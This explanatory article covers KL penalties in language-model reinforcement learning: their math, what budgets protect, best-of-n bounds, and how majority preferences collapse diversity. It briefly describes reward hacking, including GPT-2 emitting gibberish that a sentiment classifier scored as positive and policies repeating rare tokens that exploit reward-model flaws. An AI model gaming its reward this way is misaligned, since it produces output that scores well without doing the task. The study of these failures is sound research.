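# Whether KL penalties preserve a language model's capabilities, calibration and output diversity, or only its fluency

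## What is a KL penalty, and what could it preserve?

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that discourages the model from moving away from an earlier version of itself. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use the penalty mainly in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. By then the model has skill at many tasks, probabilities that track how often its answers are right, and a wide range of things it might write, all of which it could lose. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty preserves these or preserves little beyond readable text.

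### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model so that these probabilities fit a very large corpus as closely as possible. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model. The model outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

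*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of those later stages. It describes how the researchers turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step, supervised fine-tuning, produced the SFT model. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict how well people would like it. Finally, they trained the SFT model to score highly on the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward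 model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the policy is also a distribution over whole responses.

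### Why reward alone spoils the text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one experiment, the reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the model continued very different passages with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many outputs, but the model then produced more varied gibberish with the same score.

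Part of the trouble was that the classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores meant little for strings that no reviewer would write. But a better reward would not solve the whole problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy's average reward is highest when all its probability is on the best-scoring response, or on several if they tie, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the training algorithm searches perfectly. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse" and point to milder forms of it (less fluent, more repetitive samples) in earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code.

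### The penalised objective

The remedy is to subtract from the reward a charge for distance from a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model. Write π for the policy, ρ for the reference, x for a prompt and y for a response. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where E is the average over training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy, r is the reward, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of distance. For a single sampled response, Ziegler and colleagues replace the reward with

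R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · [ log π(y | x) − log ρ(y | x) ]

and the average of the bracket over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence.

*Lecture 10*, from Lambert's course on post-training, includes code that computes the bracket. The policy generates a response, and both models compute log-probabilities for the same tokens. The code then subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's at each token and adds up the differences. Suppose the policy gave the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference gave them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6. With natural logarithms, the differences are 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which sum to 1.10. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.11 from the response's reward. The sum for a single response is negative when the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference does, but the exact average over all the policy's responses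 is never below zero.

These sums are in nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability, so a response whose sum is 1.10 nats is three times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so what a penalty can protect depends heavily on the order of the two models. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ ρ), which averages over what the policy writes. The forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), averages over what the reference would write. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training pushes the policy to 0.99 and 0.01. The reverse KL is then 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. If the policy drops one answer altogether, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 nats, while the forward KL becomes infinite. The reverse KL therefore penalizes a policy heavily for writing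 what the reference would not write, but much less for no longer writing what the reference would.

Chaudhari and colleagues note that pretraining minimises the forward KL from the corpus to the model, which forces the model to leave some probability for everything the corpus contains. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning then uses the reverse KL to limit how far the model moves from the pretrained one.

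Interpreting a reported KL also requires knowing the response length. The KL of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so longer responses accumulate more. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in their human-labelled sentiment task and 6 in a task that rewarded vivid description. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets were roughly 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. At 0.42 nats per token, a 500-token response would have a KL of more than 200 nats. KL figures reported per token and per response are therefore on different scales.

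### Coefficient, budget and controller

The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence, but it does not determine the run's KL budget, which is the distance from the reference model that training actually reaches. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances. The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward while keeping β fixed has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A β of 0.05 in one paper may therefore be a stronger penalty than 0.1 in another.

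To make their runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL for some tasks and let a controller adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 15, the error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. The next update repeats the comparison. For their two summarisation tasks, the same researchers instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

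An adaptive KL controller can make the reward fall during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared runs of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with and without a controller. With no KL control, the policy reached a high reward at a much larger KL. With a controller that started from β = 0.05, the reward began to fall midway, because the policy had already drifted far and the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used an adaptive coefficient, and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20 because, in the researchers' experience, larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. That cut-off is a rule of thumb for one set-up.

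According to Lambert's lecture, practitioners have since moved back towards a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 in the open-instruct training code. Many RLVR recipes, including those for the 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL term. A policy trained with β = 0 still has a measurable KL from its starting point, but the training objective doesn't penalize it.

### What lies outside the penalty

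In the objective, x ranges only over the training prompts. If those prompts are requests for emails and stories, the penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on emails and stories. But the same weights produce all of the model's answers, so an update that raises the reward on a story can also change how the model translates, and no term in the objective measures that change.

Ouyang and colleagues found the kind of losses that make this limit matter. They trained on prompts from customers of OpenAI's API, and the trained models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that raised the likelihood of pretraining text, which was outside the prompt set.

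The choice of reference also limits what the penalty can preserve. The reference is normally a copy of the model that reinforcement learning starts from, which is usually the SFT model. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that it is practical to start there because the penalty keeps the policy near its initial state, so that state should already produce decent text. But whatever supervised fine-tuning removed is missing from the reference too, so even a very large β can only return the SFT model. Comparing a finished assistant with its pretrained base model measures the combined effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it cannot by itself show that the penalty failed.

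Ziegler and colleagues used a reference model closer to the pretrained model, but not identical to it. For the continuation tasks, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books. For all tasks, they lowered the model's sampling temperature to 0.7 or 0.5, which shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely. Their penalty therefore measured distance from a model whose output was less varied than the pretrained model's.

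### Capability, calibration and diversity

**Capability** is performance on tasks other than the one the reward covers, usually measured by accuracy on a benchmark. If a model answers 70 of 100 reading questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 64 afterwards, its accuracy has fallen by six percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax when the training was meant to make the model helpful or harmless.

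**Calibration** is agreement between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. Of the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. Here are twenty answers from an imaginary model:

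| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.15. Suppose training then raises the model's confidence in all twenty answers to 0.95 without changing the answers. Accuracy is still 11 out of 20, so a capability benchmark would show no change, but the ECE rises to 0.40.

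**Output diversity** is how much sampled responses differ. The simplest measure is the share of response pairs that are different. Suppose we ask a model ten times to name a fruit. If it answers apple four times, pear three times and fig three times, 33 of the 45 possible pairs differ, or 73%. If it answers apple nine times and pear once, only 9 pairs differ, or 20%. All these answers are acceptable, so accuracy is again unaffected. This example measures diversity per input, whereas diversity across inputs compares responses to different prompts. The unpenalised GPT-2 had neither kind, since it gave identical gibberish in response to unrelated passages.

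### Two readings of the penalty

One view is that keeping a policy close to its reference model in KL preserves the properties that matter. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty turns reward maximisation into updating a prior, which is the reference model, and that this explains why penalised training can "maintain the fluency and diversity of the original LM". The same argument could extend to knowledge. If the reference has learned a fact, it gives the false alternative a low probability, perhaps one in a thousand, and a policy that comes to assert the falsehood with near certainty incurs a KL divergence of almost 7 nats. The penalty could also preserve calibration, which is a property of the probabilities it compares. These arguments assume that the training prompts touch the fact in question and that the reference had the property to begin with.

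The penalty may instead mainly keep text natural-looking. Reverse KL penalizes gibberish heavily. If the reference gives a token one chance in a million and the policy makes it certain, that adds nearly 14 nats. Always choosing the same one of two equally natural phrasings adds only 0.69. A modest β could therefore prevent gibberish but barely discourage the policy from repeating the same phrasing. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid, and in the continuation tasks they relied on it for "coherence and topicality". They did not describe it as a general safeguard for capabilities.

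In two incidents from their work, the model stayed fluent but lost other qualities. In the first, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. They describe the result as a model that optimised for the lowest human ratings while staying close to natural language. It learned to write sexually explicit text, not gibberish, whatever the opening passage. In the second, the penalty worked correctly, but summarisation policies without supervised fine-tuning learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Their summaries were mostly accurate. In a check of 30 per dataset, 26 for Reddit and 29 for news were accurate, compared with 6 for the untrained model on each dataset. So a policy can stay fluent and become more truthful while its way of summarising narrows. Neither incident settles what the penalty preserves, because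 the researchers did not repeat these runs at several values of β.

The two readings predict different results as β rises. If staying close to the reference model preserves capabilities, calibration and diversity, then benchmark accuracy, ECE and diversity should all return steadily towards the reference's values as the KL shrinks. If the penalty protects little besides fluency, a small β should remove the gibberish, and further increases should reduce the reward while the three properties hardly recover. At a very large β the predictions are the same, because the policy barely moves, so it keeps the reference's properties but learns almost nothing. Experiments are most informative in the middle range, where the policy still gains a useful amount of reward, and their results need to include the KL reached as well as β.

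## How much change does a given KL budget allow?

The KL penalty is far larger for some kinds of damage to the policy than for others. A budget that rules out gibberish can still allow large losses of diversity or calibration, and only a very small budget protects against every kind of damage.

### What different changes cost

If an outcome has probability q under the reference model, training the model to produce it with certainty adds ln(1/q) nats of KL divergence. For a one-in-a-million token, that is 13.8 nats each time. If a prompt asks for an opinion and the reference model takes each of eight stances equally often, training the model to always take the same one adds ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

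*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this formula. It analyses rewind-and-repeat, which samples from the reference model until a response's reward reaches a threshold. The method never outputs responses below the threshold and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. If a share w of the reference model's responses reaches the threshold, the KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/w) nats. Dropping half of the reference's probability mass therefore gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while dropping a minority viewpoint that appears in 5% of its responses gives 0.05 nats.

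Overconfidence is cheap too. Moving an answer from 70% to 99% costs

0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.70) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.30) = 0.343 − 0.034 = 0.31 nats

A change that costs K nats raises the objective only if it adds more than βK to the average reward. At β = 0.05, the prices are:

| Change | Cost in nats | Reward needed at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always emit one token that the reference gives one chance in a million | 13.8 | 0.69 |
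| Always take one of eight equally likely stances | 2.08 | 0.104 |
| Drop half of the reference's probability mass | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| Raise an answer from 70% to 99% | 0.31 | 0.015 |
| Drop a viewpoint found in 5% of responses | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Small shifts in probability add far less KL than these completed changes, because near the reference the KL grows with the square of the shift. With two equally likely answers, raising one from 50% to 60% gives a KL of 0.02 nats, and raising it to 70% gives 0.08. Since the first steps add almost no KL, even a tiny difference in reward moves the best policy slightly away from the reference.

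### Why broken text costs more than lost variety

Each token's contribution to the KL depends on the text so far, so a stance adds 2.08 nats only where the response commits to it. After that, the policy can match the reference's probabilities given that stance, which adds nothing to the KL. Over a 500-token answer, losing seven of eight stances adds an average of about 0.004 nats per token.

Gibberish adds to the KL penalty at nearly every token because the reference model gives those tokens very low probability, while a narrower choice of content adds to it only once. Ten tokens with one-in-a-million probabilities add up to 138 nats, so at β = 0.05 they would need to bring in 6.9 units of reward to offset the penalty. This difference between gibberish and narrower content is the strongest theoretical argument that the penalty mainly protects fluency.

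The argument has exceptions. Broken text adds a lot to the KL only if it is frequent. If the policy emits the one-in-a-million token in 1% of its responses, this adds only 0.08 nats, even though the token has become ten thousand times as common. Repetition can also add little after a while. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a flaw in the reward model gives them high scores. If the reference gives an eleventh copy of a token a probability of 0.9 after seeing ten, each further copy adds only 0.11 nats.

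Some losses of diversity, however, require a large KL divergence. A policy that always gives the same 500-token response must assign probability 1 to each token. If the reference gives those tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.7, the KL divergence is 178 nats, which is a penalty of 8.9 units of reward at β = 0.05. The penalty therefore strongly discourages a single memorised response, but it discourages a single opinion, plot or method of solution much less if the wording varies.

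### Whether the reward covers the cost

Even when a change incurs only a small KL penalty, it improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than that penalty. If all eight stances earn the same reward, settling on one of them adds 2.08 nats of KL and no reward, so the objective falls. For the objective to rise, the reward has to favour the chosen stance by more than 0.104 on average. A reward model that slightly prefers one political position or one style of story could produce that difference.

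Even a perfectly accurate reward can make a calibrated model overconfident despite the KL penalty. Suppose a set of two-option questions is equally difficult as far as the model can predict. The model gives its preferred option 70% on each question, and that option is right 70% of the time, so the model is well calibrated. If it samples its answers, it is right with probability 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58. If training raises its confidence to 99%, it is right with probability 0.99 · 0.7 + 0.01 · 0.3 = 0.696. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the gain is 0.116, while the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.015. The gain exceeds the penalty until β reaches about 0.37. The preferred option is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's confidence in it is now 29 percentage points too high.

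The coefficient β also limits how far the best policy can move from the reference. The reference has a penalty of zero, so the best policy's KL cannot exceed its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 20 nats per response. A policy could stay within that limit while making one token certain that the reference gives a one-in-a-million chance, which adds a penalty of 0.69. Two such tokens would add a penalty larger than any possible gain in reward.

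Learned reward models usually have no such limit on their scores, as Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. If a reward model gives some strange string a high enough score, the best policy will produce it at any fixed β. A hard limit on the KL distance from the reference would prevent this. With a limit of 10 nats, for example, no reward could make a one-in-a-million token certain. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study RLHF as maximising reward within such a limit. They show that this is equivalent to the penalised form, although the β that matches a given limit depends on the rewards.

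### What a small budget guarantees

The prices show what a budget can buy. Mathematics also gives a limit on what it can buy, and this is the strongest argument for the view that closeness in KL preserves what matters. Pinsker's inequality states that

TV(π, ρ) ≤ √(KL(π ‖ ρ) / 2)

where TV, the total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. It is also the most by which the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between them. The score could be accuracy, the share of harmful replies, or the frequency of a particular opinion. At 0.02 nats, none of these can shift by more than 0.1, whatever the reward was. The limit is nearly exact in the middle of the scale: moving an answer from 50% to 60% costs 0.0201 nats, almost the smallest amount that Pinsker's inequality allows.

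At 2 nats Pinsker's limit reaches 1, and beyond that it allows any shift at all. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality continues to give a limit below 1 at larger budgets:

TV(π, ρ) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(π ‖ ρ)))

It is the tighter of the two above about 1.6 nats, but it too soon allows almost everything.

| KL per response, in nats | Largest shift by Pinsker | Largest shift by Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
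| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 (no limit) | 0.93 |
| 6 | no limit | 0.999 |
| 10 | no limit | 0.99998 |

Both inequalities allow for the worst case at every starting point, which makes them too pessimistic about rare events. Grouping responses into two classes, such as harmful and harmless, can never increase the KL. (This is the data-processing inequality, on which Mroueh's proofs rely.) Suppose the reference gives harmful replies 0.1% of the time. If the policy gives them with probability p, then

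p · ln(p / 0.001) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / 0.999)

cannot exceed the budget. At 0.02 nats this allows p to reach 1.2%, where Pinsker's inequality would allow about 10%. The rise is small in absolute terms, though it is still twelvefold.

The guarantee holds only on average over the training prompts, because the objective averages the KL over them. An average of 0.02 nats could mean 2 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest, and on that one prompt Pinsker's inequality doesn't limit the change. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, train models to withstand any later fine-tuning that stays within a certain average KL. They limit the average, rather than the KL on each prompt, so that fine-tuning can change a model a great deal on the prompts it uses.

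A budget small enough to protect every score also limits what training can achieve. The inequality applies to the reward as well, so at 0.02 nats a success rate can rise by at most ten percentage points. Mroueh extends the limit to unbounded rewards whose extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution:

gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

where σ describes the spread of rewards among the reference's responses (for normally distributed rewards, it is the standard deviation). The gain is then at most 0.2σ at 0.02 nats and 2σ at 2 nats. No better algorithm can exceed this, Mroueh points out. Only a reward with heavier tails can. A ten-point rise in success may well be worth having, but larger gains require budgets at which Pinsker's inequality no longer protects much else.

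### Best-of-16 as a yardstick

A simple sampling method helps to give these numbers a scale. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the best. It changes no weights, yet it defines a new policy, and researchers can compare its distance from the reference with that of a trained model. Its KL is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which for n = 16 is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. If a person or program compares its response with an ordinary one using the same reward, best-of-16 wins at most 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time.

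Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula for the KL of best-of-n, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound and can be far above the true value. If the reference has two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, best-of-n can never be more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, however large n becomes. A prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" leaves similarly little room for variation. For long, varied responses, the formula is close to exact.

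Best-of-16 cannot produce text that the reference would not produce, and it makes no response more than 16 times as likely as before. A string of gibberish with one chance in a million could rise to at most 16 in a million. But the method can still do great damage to other properties. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, derive the exact limit. If some score between 0 and 1 averages q under the reference, best-of-n can raise it to at most

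1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The same reasoning, applied to one minus the score, shows that best-of-n can lower the score from q to qⁿ at worst. With n = 16, a model that is right 70% of the time could fall to 0.7¹⁶, or 0.3%, if the reward model ranked every wrong answer above every right one, even though all its responses would still be samples from the reference. If the reward had nothing to do with correctness, accuracy would stay at 70% and the KL would be the same, about 1.84 nats.

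The exact limit also allows less change in properties that start near 0 or 1. If the reference model gives a harmful reply 0.1% of the time, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 1.6%, while Pinsker's inequality would allow 96%. For best-of-10, Kulynych and Asoodeh found that their limit was 14 percentage points tighter than Pinsker's at the least favourable starting value and 83 points tighter near 0 or 1. Mroueh's formula for total variation gives 0.78 as the largest shift that best-of-16 can cause in any score.

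Mroueh also gives a limit for the forward KL of best-of-n, which is n − 1 − ln n. For n = 16 this is 12.2 nats, more than six times the limit for the reverse KL. Best-of-16 almost eliminates the low-scoring responses that the reference would have written, but their loss adds very little to the reverse KL, which is the usual penalty.

At n = 1,000, the formula gives best-of-n a KL of 5.9 nats, and some score could shift by 0.99. A KL of that size does not guarantee that the reference model's capabilities survive. Beirami and colleagues recommend best-of-n with n below 1,000 for its balance of reward and distance, and they make the common claim that a small KL is desirable because it implies that the reference model's capabilities are "largely preserved". The capabilities may well survive in practice, since few rewards favour wrong answers, but one would have to know what the reward favours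 to be sure.

### The penalty as a substitute for supervised training

*InfAlign* (2024), a paper on training models for how people will sample from them, gives an argument for preservation that does not depend on these inequalities. It argues that the penalty makes reinforcement learning equivalent to fitting the supervised fine-tuning examples while also earning reward. If so, the policy would keep what those examples taught it, much as InstructGPT kept its reading and translation skills when Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the updates.

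The proof covers log-linear models, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, minus a term A that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the weights θ change in training. The proof replaces the KL penalty with

A(θ) − A(θ₀) − (θ − θ₀) · ∇A(θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the weights after supervised fine-tuning. At θ₀, the gradient ∇A equals the average features of the supervised examples. The expression then turns into the ordinary supervised loss plus a constant, and the two training problems have the same solution.

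However, this expression is the forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), and the theorem is about the reverse. The equivalence is exact for a forward-KL penalty, but for the usual reverse-KL penalty it holds only approximately, when the policy stays close enough to the reference that the two divergences nearly agree. Otherwise, the results can differ greatly. Suppose the supervised data contain two answers equally often, the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and β is 0.05. Training on the data and the reward together leaves the second answer with a probability of 2.4%. The best policy under the reverse-KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, which leaves the second answer with a probability of about two in a billion.

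So the equivalence supports the preservation view at small budgets, where Pinsker's inequality already supports it, and for forward-KL penalties at any budget. For the penalty most developers use, it adds little at the KL distances where most of the reward is. The proof also assumes fixed features, whereas neural networks learn theirs.

### Budgets in practice

Most KL distances that researchers report for whole responses are too large for the inequalities to be useful. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats for short continuations, and even at those distances the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality allows some score to shift by 0.999 or more. Their sentiment target was more than five times the KL distance of best-of-16. Lambert reports that algorithms such as PPO, which change the model's weights, produce much larger KL distances than best-of-n does, and that researchers monitor KL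 during training partly because a very large value can indicate a bug.

Other reports give the distance per token, which is a much smaller number. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model to be safe, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without any KL penalty. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the share of weights that could change. Most runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of the safety-trained model, and the models' helpfulness scores nearly collapsed at around that distance. This was ordinary fine-tuning after RLHF, so the figure measures drift from the finished model and does not directly measure how far RLHF had moved that model from its own reference.

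A KL of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats over a 200-token answer. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the per-token figure limits the shift in any score to 0.39, but only for the choice of a single token. To guarantee a shift of at most 0.1 in any score of a 500-token response, the KL would have to stay below 0.00004 nats per token. Converting per-token KL to a total for the whole response matters especially for RLVR, where responses can run to thousands of tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution is 10 nats from the reference. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and the version Sabbaghi and colleagues use averages its KL estimate over the tokens of each response.

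The total KL can be large even when some properties have not changed. If a benchmark grades only the final answer, the score depends only on the distribution of final answers, whose KL can be anywhere between zero and the KL of the whole response. A total of sixty nats could come entirely from a new layout and a friendlier tone. It could also include the 0.31 nats that take an answer from 70% to 99% probability, and nobody could detect that change from the total.

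More detailed measurements can narrow the range. The KL is an average of the log probability ratios between two models, while Kulynych and Asoodeh use the whole distribution of those ratios. They sample responses from the original model, compute how much more or less likely each one is under the changed model, and sort the responses by that ratio. The sorted list gives the most that any score could change from its starting value. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with outputs of up to 512 tokens, moving the model to different serving software and also compressing its weights. For the software change alone, their method limited the possible change in the rate of compliance with harmful requests on the StrongREJECT benchmark to about five percentage points, while the limits computed from the KL were too loose to be useful. For the compressed models, even the more detailed method gave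 wide limits, and in one case the measured rate came close to the lower limit.

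## Does the KL-penalised objective ask for diverse outputs?

A KL budget limits how far a policy can move from the reference. For a given reward and β, we can also work out the exact policy that maximises the penalised objective, and therefore how much diversity would remain if training reached that optimum.

### The ideal policy

Korbak and colleagues derive the best policy in an appendix, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short version of the same proof. For a single prompt, with the KL divergence written out, the objective is

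J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · E[ log π(y) − log ρ(y) ]

where both averages are over the policy's own responses. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the second bracket:

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y) − log( ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The product ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is positive for every response the reference could write, but the products do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

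π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* maximises the objective, and training under a KL penalty amounts to fitting the policy to π*.

Here is the ideal policy for an imaginary prompt with three possible responses, the second almost as good as the first:

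| Response | Reward | Reference | Ideal, β = 1 | Ideal, β = 0.1 | Ideal, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 50% | 59.2% | 81.9% | 99.997% |
| Second | 0.9 | 30% | 32.1% | 18.1% | 0.003% |
| Third | 0 | 20% | 8.7% | 0.0015% | almost 0 |

At β = 0.1 the policy has dropped the bad response and kept the good alternative. At β = 0.01 it has dropped both.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

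The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues take the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On this reading, training updates the reference model's distribution over responses, given that good responses have high rewards. Fitting π to π* by minimising a KL divergence is then variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute directly.

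Korbak and colleagues support this reading by noting that reward maximisation without the KL term ends in degenerate text. They also note that Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution without maximising a reward, gets results comparable to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that the penalised method works because it minimises divergence from a target distribution.

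A posterior can still be very narrow, however. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as observing the same evidence ten times, and few priors stay diverse after an update that strong. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that weakening the penalty turns a modest update into one that takes the evidence as close to absolute truth. The Bayesian reading therefore explains how the penalty can preserve diversity, but whether it does depends on β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

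Training can go wrong because developers specify the wrong target or because it fails to reach the right one. Researchers who study the loss of output diversity disagree about which of these causes it.

### Whether diversity is worth wanting

Korbak and colleagues wrote that even if one response were truly the best, we would not want the model to produce only that response. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader disagreed. The reader objected to collapse onto gibberish, and to collapse during training because it can stop a policy from finding better responses, but not to collapse onto the best response. On this view, the KL term is a trick that helps optimisation, and anyone who values diversity should write it into the objective. Participants traced the dispute to what people want a language model to be. Someone building a decision-maker has only practical reasons to stay near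 the original distribution, while someone who wants a store of knowledge and common sense may value closeness to human writing for its own sake.

The paper gives practical reasons to want more than the best answer, even in translation or summarisation. A full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. The most likely output is also often poor, and methods that draw many samples and look for agreement among them do better. These reasons apply even to someone who wants only one answer, but they don't justify every kind of variety. Few users would benefit from a model that gives the capital of France in ten different phrasings, though it is more diverse than one that always uses the same sentence.

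### When raters disagree

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, applied the formula for the ideal policy to a reward model trained on people who disagree. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links preferences to rewards:

share of raters preferring y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

If 80% of raters prefer y, the fitted rewards differ by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing this difference by β and exponentiating gives 4 to the power 1/β, the factor by which the reference's odds are multiplied in the ideal policy. If the reference gives both responses equal probability, the odds are 4 to 1 at β = 1, the same split as among the raters. At β = 0.1 they are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The same is true of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same ideal policy but fits the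 policy to pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

The majority preference dominates because the KL penalties in the previous section are small compared with the gain in reward. Moving from an even split to near certainty has a KL of 0.69 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.069. The same move raises the average reward by 0.69, ten times the penalty.

Smaller majorities also grow, at a rate that depends strongly on β:

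| Raters who prefer the answer | Ideal policy, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues say that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. They extend the result to more than two answers, with the added assumption that a single set of rewards can reproduce the raters' preferences. In one of their examples, people are asked how to reduce income inequality, and 55% favour a higher minimum wage while 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other measures. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the minimum-wage answer 99.996% of the time.

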